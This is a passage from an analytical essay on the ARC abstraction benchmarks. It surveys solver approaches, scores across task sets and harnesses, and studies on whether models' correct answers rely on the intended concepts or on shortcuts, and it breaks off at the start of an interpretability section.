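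CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network for each puzzle, starting from 76,000 random weights and using only that puzzle as data. Training takes about 20 minutes and minimizes the length of the puzzle's description, which includes the weights' contribution and any information they fail to capture. The network then fills in the missing grid. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

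Statistical pattern completion can't explain that 20%, at least if "earlier data" excludes the puzzle's own demonstrations. Instead of earlier data, CompressARC relies on useful assumptions about grids that Liao and Gu built into the design of its network. It resembles the symbolic solvers in this respect, though it has no list of operations.

Small networks have done much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Its tasks combine several rules, and a network that has seen each rule separately may be unable to combine them. But the gap has started to close. Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026* a 76-million-weight model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

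### Reasoning models and coding agents

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize called the result a "breakthrough". Both scores were well above the 53.5% that had just won the competition, though the competition entries ran on a tiny fraction of the hardware. Chollet and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model's chain of thought can be read as a program in ordinary language. These chains vary greatly in length. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (words or parts of words), while its slower version, Deep Think, wrote 138,000.

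Other developers moved the trial and error outside the model. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept the ones that reproduced the demonstrations. Jeremy Berman added an evolutionary process in which the model revised its most promising programs, and later had it write the rules in English instead of Python. With Grok-4, the English version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). In late 2025, Poetiq's software had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

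In a coding agent, the model itself controls when to write a program, run it, look at the result and try something else. In Frieder's system, several agents work on each ARC-AGI-2 task in separate workspaces, each building and testing a program. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids, so the final answer doesn't have to come directly from a program.

Much of the work went into fitting a large open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, onto the competition's four graphics processors. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Frieder removed some of these experts, stored the rest with only three bits per weight, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. One of the selected entries also used weights trained on recordings of the agents at work through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model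 for successful attempts. Frieder concludes that none of these choices alone explains the score of 87.22%, which is the meaning of "no silver bullets" in the title.

Nguyen and Trinh used the same open model with a tool for checking programs and scored 56.67%, so about 30 points depended on how the developers used the model. Useful changes can be routine. In their experiments with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, the score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because they enforced a limit on thinking time, had the model write a program to check each answer, and gave every test input one long attempt before giving any a second.

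ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the competition's target as 85% on the private tasks. Four teams passed it in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not subject to the competition's hardware limits, reached 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

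### Scores on each set of tasks

Scores on different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. Anyone can download the *public evaluation* tasks. ARC Prize doesn't publish the *semi-private* tasks, but it sends them to companies' servers to test commercial models. It doesn't send companies the *private* tasks, which decide the competition. Everyone can see the scores on the competition's "public leaderboard", but for ARC-AGI-2 those scores come from the semi-private tasks.

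| Tasks | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 2024 | Li and colleagues, both methods | 26.5% |
| | 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | 45% |
| | 2026 | Vakde, small transformer | 44% |
| | 2026 | Hu and colleagues, vision network | 60.4% |
| | Nov 2026 | *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | 50.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | Dec 2024 | o3-preview | 76% |
| | Dec 2024 | o3-preview, more computing | 88% |
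| ARC-AGI-1, private | Nov 2024 | The ARChitects | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | 7.8% |
| | 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct answers | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% |
| | Nov 2026 | Nguyen and Trinh | 56.67% |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| | Dec 2026 | Frieder | 87.22% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private | Nov 2025 | NVARC | 24.03% |
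| | Dec 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Mar 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, competition | Dec 2026 | Tufa Labs | 72.56% |

### How the harness changes the score

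A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it the puzzle, runs the code it writes and stores its notes. It matters most on ARC-AGI-3, where a game can take hundreds of moves and a player has to remember what earlier moves did.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material when it grew too long. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it excludes company-specific settings from its scores to keep the comparison fair.

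ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a standard harness and an adapted one. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. Faisal reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than both models on the standard harness, with 81.2% according to Faisal and 79% according to Mowshowitz.

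GPT-6 Astra has the same weights in both harnesses, but it scores 37 points higher in the one that preserves its earlier reasoning. This supports Hofstadter's claim that thought needs a temporary working area in which to build and keep structures.

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. With the standard harness, the test cost less at the highest reasoning setting (about $26,000) than at the medium setting ($48,000), because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

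Some harnesses require such rules from the start. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one in which a model turns the grid into objects, variables and relations, then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them. The harness compares these predictions with what has already happened in the game, and the model revises its description or its program when the two don't match. Forbus and colleagues proposed a similar design when arguing against Chalmers and colleagues, with separate steps for describing and reasoning that can correct each other.

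Zeng and colleagues' harness reached about 99% on the public games with Claude models. Another harness, by NVIDIA (2026), raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Developers can study the public games while they build a harness, so the hidden games better test whether it works on new ones. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its agents try short batches of actions and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the ideas they have ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though one selected entry switched after six hours to weights from reinforcement learning.

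### Whether a network that checks its rules is still completing patterns

Coding agents make it harder to choose between relational matching and statistical pattern completion as explanations, because they write explicit rules as programs, which a computer then runs. They may still be completing patterns, since the network generates each program as text that its training made likely. Running the programs only selects among these proposals, so it can't find a rule that the network never writes.

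Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When their evolutionary search built programs from 91 operations without a language model, it found no program that reproduced all the demonstrations for any of the 120 tasks. When it started from programs the language model had written, it found one for 106 tasks. At least in that experiment, most of the discovery came from the language model. Reproducing the demonstrations didn't guarantee a correct answer, since the system solved at most 68 of those 106 tasks. When several programs fit the demonstrations, which one the system submitted depended largely on what the model had happened to write.

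Chollet and colleagues made a related point in January 2026, writing that AI reasoning performance "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". They meant that a reasoning model can reliably automate a kind of task if its training data covered the necessary knowledge and something can check its answers. In ARC, the demonstrations in each task provide that check.

The case on the other side starts from the definition. Statistical pattern completion produces the *most likely* continuation, and a solver that checks its rules need not do that. Suppose the right program for the bar puzzle makes up only one in 500 of those a network writes, and that the more common ones repaint a bar according to its position. Li and colleagues drew 2,048 programs per task. The chance that at least one of these is right is

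1 − (499/500)²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 0.98.

The second demonstration rules out the programs based on position but not the rare one. The network's top answer was wrong, but the system still solves the puzzle by using information from the puzzle and from running code.

The finished program also still works when surface details change. If it compares the lengths of two bars, it works for any colours and for bars of 14 and 15 cells, which a network might miscount. The idea for the program came from earlier data, but that doesn't seem a strong objection either, because people's hunches also come from experience and, on Hofstadter's account, from likeness to earlier cases.

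I think the second case is stronger for the system as a whole, and the first for the network inside it. An agent that writes a rule, sees it fail and writes a better one isn't completing surface patterns in the narrow sense, but the rules it proposes may still depend heavily on surface features. If it proposed good rules for grids but poor ones for the same puzzles in an unfamiliar format, checking those rules would not be enough to solve the puzzles.

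Ruling out pattern completion also does not establish relational matching. A coding agent can find a working program without ever pairing the parts of one demonstration with those of another, just as icecuber did. It may be best to think of the agent as a symbolic search with a far better source of candidate programs. Whether the network finds those candidates by analogy depends on its internal computation.

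This argument also doesn't apply to all the high scores, since Gemini 3.5 Flash did better without programs. A reasoning model can check a rule by working through the demonstrations in its chain of thought, but the network generates this check as text and can make mistakes in it.

### Training data, synthetic puzzles and computing power

Critics of the high scores have three main objections, and the simplest is that models have already seen the answers. The public tasks have been online for years, and in 2025 the foundation noticed models using the correct colour names for ARC's digits in their reasoning, though the prompt didn't mention colours. Those models had almost certainly trained on ARC data. Companies' servers have also received the semi-private tasks. But none of this could have supplied the answers to the private tasks, which competition entries attempt without internet access,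 so the simple form of the objection doesn't apply to Chen's 91.25%.

A model can solve a task it has never seen if it has trained on enough tasks with similar rules. ARC Prize argues that nobody can memorise the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. That is true, but a model can still memorise ideas common to many games, such as keys that open doors.

The objection to synthetic puzzles is that developers use them to make a network familiar with ARC's concepts. Li and colleagues found that adding more synthetic puzzles kept improving the results, while adding more hand-written seeds soon stopped helping. They suspect that 100 seeds had already introduced nearly all the important concepts. This fits Chollet's view that ARC recombines a fairly small number of ideas, and it suggests that a developer can cover many of those ideas in advance.

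Nguyen and Trinh found evidence that supports this objection as much as it weakens it. They built 12,000 rules and 95,993 puzzles, and checked that simple shortcuts such as cropping or swapping two colours would not solve them. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised NVARC's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, but a version that also trained on all the synthetic puzzles scored 28.61%. Identical runs typically differ by about 2 points. NVARC had already trained on a great many synthetic puzzles, and the new ones didn't look much like ARC. Their grids had about twice as many cells, and the output was the same size as the input in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. We should expect this result if training helps mainly when the practice resembles the test.

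The small networks are better evidence that synthetic puzzles aren't necessary for a respectable score on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's model scored 44% and Hu and colleagues' model scored 60.4%, both without training on text or a large set of synthetic puzzles. The evidence is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, where Vakde's model scored only 7%.

o3-preview and Poetiq's software both got higher scores by using much more computing power on each task, and on Chollet's definition, skill gained this way is poor evidence of intelligence. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that reaching the target accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently would take new scientific ideas. By December, four teams had passed 85% within the competition's limits. Those limits are fairly tight. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. An entry has twelve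 hours to finish 240 tasks, an average of three minutes per task, which is close to the 2.7 minutes that people took.

Some solvers for the first edition, ARC-AGI-1, use far less computation. The 150-million-parameter model in *BDH-CQ* (2026) solved 29.5% of the public evaluation tasks in under one second of GPU time each.

Vakde's 67 cents includes the cost of training the network, but the other figures leave out the cost of training the model beforehand. For Frieder's agents, that omitted cost includes training a large language model on a vast amount of text and code, which people don't need to solve the same puzzles. Chollet's definition counts such prior experience against a system, so by that measure the cheap small networks may be more impressive, although they solve far fewer puzzles.

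## Whether correct answers rest on the intended concept

ARC scores depend only on the finished grids. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well someone does on a test, from *competence*, the general ability the test should measure. A pupil who has memorised the answers performs well without being able to do the sums, and one who understands the sums may still write a digit in the wrong column.

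For ARC, the relevant competence is seeing a puzzle in terms of the intended concept. A solver can get the bar puzzle fully right with the rival rule, "at least three cells", without using that concept.

### Puzzles grouped by concept

Most ARC tasks test their rule only once. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, pointed out that a solver might answer a counting puzzle correctly by a strategy unrelated to counting. They therefore chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "center" and "order", and wrote ten tasks by hand for each. Every task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. They kept the tasks simple so that failures would reflect a weak grasp of the concept more than the difficulty of the puzzle.

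The tasks within a group look quite different. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a gray line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they aren't. A shortcut that works on one of these tasks will probably fail on the others. A solver could still have a separate shortcut for each task, but that becomes less likely as the group gets larger and more varied.

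In 2023, with three guesses per test input, people averaged 91% across the 16 groups, compared with 51% for the search program icecuber and 19% for GPT-4. People outscored both in every group, and their lowest average was 83%, for "order". These figures exclude 67 of the 482 participants, whom Moskvichev and colleagues removed for failing very easy tasks or writing nonsense explanations.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

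Asking solvers to state their rule is a more direct way to find out which rule they followed. Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test inputs to three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt and had to give both an output grid and its rule in words. The human rules came from the 2023 study, in which people who solved a test input then described how they did it.

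When the models received the grids as digits, o3 got 77.1% right, slightly more than the 73% that people got on their first attempt. Gemini got 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, though Claude would have reached 72.5% if Beger and colleagues had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

They then graded the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. One person graded each rule and a second reviewed it. When four people separately graded the same 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time on average.

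In one task, the grid shows several objects and the solver has to remove the top and bottom ones. A participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digits that stand for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule happens to fit the demonstrations, but it led to a wrong grid. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the demonstrations.

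An unintended rule can also produce a correct grid. In another task, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to put the least frequent values in numerical order and take the second. This gave the correct answer, although the order of the digits means nothing in ARC.

The table shows what percentage of the rules behind the correct grids fell into each category. The models could run Python in this part of the study, which changed o3's accuracy only slightly, to 75.6%.

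| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Counting only correct grids with intended rules would reduce o3's score from 75.6% to 55%. Without Python, 32% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

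Some of the shortcuts are ingenious. In one task, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a pile. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works because the shapes on top hide part of the lowest one. The rule would fail if a thin cross were on top of the pile. Of the rules that fitted the demonstrations for this concept, 71% were unintended, the highest share for any concept. The models also wrote more about cells, rows and numbers than people did, and less about objects and shapes.

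For more than half of its wrong grids, o3 gave a rule that fitted every demonstration but produced a different answer from the intended rule on the test input.

### When the models saw pictures

Beger and colleagues also gave the models the puzzles as images, and accuracy fell sharply. o3 scored 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could use Python to analyse the image. Claude and Gemini stayed below 7% even with Python.

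The models' rules were correct more often than their grids. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the test inputs, Gemini on 23.5% and Claude on 14.4%. All three often had the right idea but drew the wrong grid, because they misjudged its size, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Accuracy overstated the models' competence when they read digits and understated it when they looked at pictures.

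### How fair the comparison with people is

The 7% figure for people depends on how we treat the rules that Beger and colleagues couldn't classify. It rises to 9% if we leave those rules out, and to 26%, almost the same as o3's, if we count them all as unintended or incorrect. It seems unlikely that they all were, since vague answers come more often from haste than from an elaborate shortcut, but the true difference between people and o3 may well be smaller than 20 points. Nobody collected rules from people whose grids were wrong, so we can't compare the rules behind incorrect answers.

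People also saw coloured squares, while the models read digits. Colours don't suggest rules about which is greater, as digits do. People given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, but no one has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they were disputing whether high scores on digits show humanlike abstraction, and that the scores don't show this whatever people would do with digits. I think this is right, but it leaves open whether the shortcuts come from how the models reason or from the digit format. When o3 produced a correct grid, it gave the intended rule about as often for pictures (70%) as for digits (73%), which suggests that the format isn't the whole explanation. However, o3 may have used Python to turn the pictures back into numbers.

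A model could also state one rule and follow another, but this is less of a worry because the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of cases. However, on a sample of 48 test inputs, each model's rule got the same grade in three separate runs only about 55% of the time. The overall percentages hardly changed between runs, so we can say how often a model uses shortcuts, but not that it always uses one on a particular puzzle.

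The three models are now old. In a small follow-up on ARC's own public evaluation tasks, Beger and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as & and @. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, averaged over two runs. GPT-5.2 seems to have depended partly on the usual digits, perhaps because it had trained on so many ARC grids. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but we can't infer that from high scores on the usual format.

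### A hundred new tasks for each concept

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new tasks that covers the same 16 concepts.

A program builds each task from a *layout*, which places the objects on the grid, a *selector*, which picks out the objects to change, and an *action*, which changes them. In the bar puzzle, the layout is two bars in a row, the selector is "the longer bar", and the action is to recolour it. Replacing the selector with "the bar on the left" would change the concept but not the action. The program can generate any number of examples of each task. Mondorf and colleagues used three demonstrations and ten test inputs per task. They checked every task by hand and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Someone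 who hadn't designed the tasks then named the intended concept for 97% of them.

All the models tested have weights that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%. These models averaged much lower scores than on the original ConceptARC. The drop could mean that the old puzzles were in their training data, but the new ones may also be harder. For example, the answer to a counting task is now often a set of stripes drawn over the input, whereas in the original it was usually a separate bar.

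Qwen3.5-27B did best where the rule depended on position, with 83% for "center" and 73% for "above and below". It did worst where it had to compare or count objects, with 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". "Longer than" also belongs in the second group. We would expect roughly this pattern from Gentner's theory, since "same" and "different" are relations between objects, but "above" is also a relation and the model did much better on it. The number of things the model has to keep track of may matter more than whether the rule is relational.

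The ten test inputs give a better idea of whether a model has a rule that it can rely on. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten on 93% of tasks, but all ten on only 23%. If it either had the right rule or didn't, and never slipped, both figures would equal its overall accuracy of 63%. If every test input were an independent gamble, it would solve all ten only about once in a hundred tasks:

0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

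The actual result is between these extremes. The model's successes cluster by task, but on most tasks it solves some test inputs and fails others.

Some of those failures are probably slips. A solver that always found the intended rule but had a 10% chance of drawing each grid incorrectly would solve all ten only 35% of the time. We can't tell from the grids alone whether a failure was a slip or came from a rule that works only on some inputs, and Mondorf and colleagues did not grade the models' rules. They also compared the models only with one another, not with people, who make slips too.

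An experiment with a small vision network suggests that missing information is part of the problem. Mondorf and colleagues trained the network, of a kind that Hu and colleagues designed for ARC, from scratch on the three demonstrations of every task. It solved 18% of the test inputs and got all ten inputs right on 2% of tasks. With 24 demonstrations per task, it solved 77% and got all ten right on 58% of tasks, more than any of the language models had managed with three. Extra demonstrations rule out shortcuts, but ARC is meant to test learning from a few examples, and the network did badly when it had only three.

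### Which tasks look alike inside a network

Mondorf and colleagues also examined what the networks computed while reading the tasks. At each layer, a language model represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this list just after the model read the third demonstration. They repeated this with eight different sets of demonstrations and averaged the results to get one list h for each task.

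They then asked whether tasks that share a label have similar lists. Take a task i, another task j with the same label, and a third task k with a different one. The score for that kind of label is the probability that

d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ),

where d measures how far apart the directions of two lists are. A score of 50% means that the label makes no difference.

In Qwen3.5-27B, tasks with similar layouts were closest together in the early layers, and tasks with the same action were closest together in later ones. At the layer where grouping by action was strongest, the scores were 73.4% for the action, 64.5% for the concept, 62.5% for the layout and 57.7% for the selector. Tasks with the same action tend to look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks with similar grids. The action score fell slightly, to 71.6%.

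So the model represents "recolour these" or "move these" in a way that carries over between tasks with quite different scenes. This is a real abstraction, but not mainly the one the designers intended. The score for concepts is also slightly inflated, because half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "clean up", are themselves actions.

The low score for the selector seems more important here. In a task like the bar puzzle, the selector contains the relation "longer than", and the action is only what happens next. If the model matched tasks mainly by the relations that pick out the objects, we would expect this score to be high. But a model could record the relation in a small part of its list, where it would hardly affect a measure of overall distance. It might also work out which objects to select only when it reaches the test input. Mondorf and colleagues found a correlation, but they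 did not alter the lists to see whether the answers would change.

### What the mistakes have in common

Wrong answers can also show how a solver approached a puzzle. *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Gustaw Opiełka and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models on simplified ARC puzzles suitable for children. Both children and adults beat most of the models of the time. When the models and the youngest children made mistakes, they had often just copied part of the puzzle. In their other mistakes, people more often showed some grasp of the concept, such as inside and outside, while the models more often combined the given grids in simple ways.

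Models' mistakes have since become more like people's. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, November 2026) tried to reconstruct the rule behind each of 6,261 different wrong grids that people had produced on ARC-AGI-1. They did the same for wrong grids from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

For each wrong grid, they started with a program that solves the task correctly. A language model proposed changes to a few lines of this program, and they ran each changed version on the test input. They kept a version only if its output matched the wrong grid, allowing at most one or two different cells in larger grids. They found such a version for 49% of people's mistakes and for 52% to 63% of the models', depending on the model and its effort. A mistake that a slightly altered program can reproduce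 probably follows some rule.

In one task, the solver has to recolour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. Many people instead made the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third. In another task, the solver has to build a larger grid from four copies of the input, each turned a further 90 degrees. Some people made the four copies but didn't turn them.

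LeGris and colleagues found the same three habits in people and in models.

The first was oversimplifying. The reconstructed programs were shorter than the correct ones, but some shortening was inevitable because the method can never lengthen a program. LeGris and colleagues measured this effect by running the same procedure on correct grids. On the training tasks, the programs for people's mistakes were 19% shorter than the originals, against 5% for the correct grids. The models' programs also shrank more than the method alone would produce, by 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 29% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. GPT-OSS-120B simplified less when it reasoned for longer.

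The second was settling for a partial rule, one that fitted some of the demonstrations but not all. About 21% of the human mistakes that the researchers could reconstruct followed such a rule. For the models, the share ranged from 20% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 40% for Qwen3.5-27B. People's partial rules tended to fit the first demonstrations on the screen. People may stop checking once a rule has worked once or twice, though designers may also put the simplest demonstration first.

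The third and most common kind of mistake was using the wrong feature, as when people chose the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. It accounted for 45% of the human mistakes and 43% to 64% of the models'. In many of these cases, people and models relied on something easier to see, such as a position or a fixed colour, instead of comparing objects.

These results appear to conflict with those of Beger and colleagues, who found that models depart from the intended concept much more often than people do. This is partly because Beger and colleagues looked mainly at the rules behind correct grids, while LeGris and colleagues looked only at wrong grids. LeGris and colleagues also began with the intended program and changed a few lines, so they could find only mistakes close to the intended rule. A rule about the numerical order of the colours, or about how much of a rectangle a shape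 fills, would usually be too far from the intended program to be found this way. The half of the mistakes that they couldn't reconstruct may contain most of these strange rules, and people and models could differ more there.

Even the reconstructed mistakes differed between people and models. Rules that fitted every demonstration but still gave the wrong answer made up 1.7% of people's mistakes and 6.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The models' programs more often contained extra arithmetic, while people were more likely to leave out a drawing or colouring step. People and models also found different tasks hard. Their success rates had a correlation of only about 0.3, compared with at least 0.49 between any two models. People and models therefore seem to make similar kinds of mistakes, but on different puzzles.

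### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it to one new case. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this by asking models to use each rule in five further ways. For the bar puzzle, a model would have to do the following:

- write a program that carries out the rule on any suitable row;
- judge whether pairs such as 1 1 0 3 → 3 3 0 3 follow it (this one does);
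- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a faulty pair, such as 8 8 0 1 → 8 8 0 8, whose output should be 1 1 0 1;
- work backwards from an output such as 4 4 0 4 4 4 to a possible input, such as 4 4 0 6 6 6.

They tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks they wrote. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model produced the correct output grid, as in the normal test, and the percentage on which it passed all five further tests.

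| Model | Public tasks, grid | Public tasks, all five | New tasks, grid | New tasks, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 17 | 2 |

Simple probability explains much of the large drop from the first column to the second. A model that passed each of five independent tests 87% of the time would pass all five only about half the time. Multiplying Gemini's five separate scores gives 40%, but its actual score for passing all five was 58%, so its successes tended to fall on the same tasks.

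In a further test, Beger and colleagues took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time when asked five different kinds of question, and 20.2% of the time when asked one kind five times. Most of these failures therefore come from ordinary inconsistency rather than from changing the kind of question. Without the questions about inventing a pair, the two figures were almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

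Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model's program was right and its answer to another question was wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so this low figure is less surprising than it may seem. The frequency of wrong answers seems to me more informative. Their counts for the public tasks imply that models that had written a correct program still misjudged about 7% of the pairs they were shown, and failed about 10% of the time when working backwards and 16% when inventing a pair.

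That is a fairly modest amount of contradiction, and the test procedure can explain some of it. Each question went to the model in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations, whereas a person would remember it from one question to the next. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and no people took the five further tests.

The results on the new tasks are harder to explain away. GPT-5.4's score for ordinary output grids fell from 84% to 31%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 88% to 64%. Beger and colleagues estimate that the new tasks are harder than those of ARC-AGI-1 and easier than those of ARC-AGI-2. They kept a task only if a colleague who hadn't written it could solve it. Greater difficulty probably explains part of the fall, and familiarity with the public tasks may explain much of the rest.

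### The same structure in different content

Every test so far uses grids, so the things being compared always look somewhat alike. Hofstadter's analogies, such as the Danish pier, link things that look less alike. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested such analogies in *GEB-Bench*, which was inspired by his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. They chose 25 structures, including recursion, symmetry and tiling, and expressed each in pictures, stories and a mathematical statement. For example, a model is given a picture and must choose which of four stories has the same structure.

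They also asked the models to name the structure of each picture and story separately, choosing from a list of four. On questions where a model had named the structure of the picture and all four stories correctly, GPT-5.5 still chose the right story only 76.0% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. In one question, the picture showed a wall of identical compartments, an example of tiling, and the right story repeated one sentence pattern with different characters. Gemini labelled both correctly but chose a story in which two speakers took turns.

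Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognising a structure doesn't ensure that a model can match it across different content. This may be too harsh, because the models had a list of names and descriptions when they named the structures but not when they matched a picture to a story. The matching question also gave no indication that the structure lay in how the story was told rather than in what happened in it. Goodman's objection applies here, because the question leaves open which likeness matters. The models could find the likeness quite well when they knew which one to look for. Once they were told the picture's structure, GPT-5.5 chose the right story 87% of the time and Gemini 96%, compared with 71% and 67% on all the questions.

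Some of the questions are also unclear. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the pictures without seeing the intended answers, and judged the intended structure to be the only good fit for only 39% of them. Several structures fitted another 45%. On the roughly 31 questions where the picture and all four stories each had only one good label, GPT-5.5 got 84% right and Gemini 81%. These scores are higher, but the models would have got 97% and 94% by naming the structure of the picture and of each story separately, then picking the story whose name matched the picture's. ARC tasks leave less doubt about which likeness counts, because every demonstration repeats it.

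## Relational processing inside neural networks

A solver's answers, stated rules and mistakes are indirect evidence of how it works. With a neural network, researchers can also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change some of them to see how the answer is affected. A network that matches relations has to represent an object's role, such as "the shorter bar", separately from its appearance, and then use that role to find the right object in a new case. Several recent studies have found signs of both abilities, though in patterns far simpler than an ARC task.

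### How attention moves information

Most of these studies examine transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these lists. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. From each token's list, a head computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token i with the key of every token j so far, then adds a mixture of the values to token i's list:

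Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where the weight wᵢⱼ is larger the better query i matches key j. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the match determines where the information comes from, and the value determines what the head retrieves.

If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later contains "Aunt" again, an *induction head* matches the second "Aunt" to the first and predicts "Sally". This depends on a particular word recurring, so it doesn't help with a pattern that continues in new words.

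### Three steps for an ABA pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism that does work on new words. They gave language models problems like this one, whose words are invented:

| | |
|---|---|
| First example | mip dax mip |
| Second example | tov rel tov |
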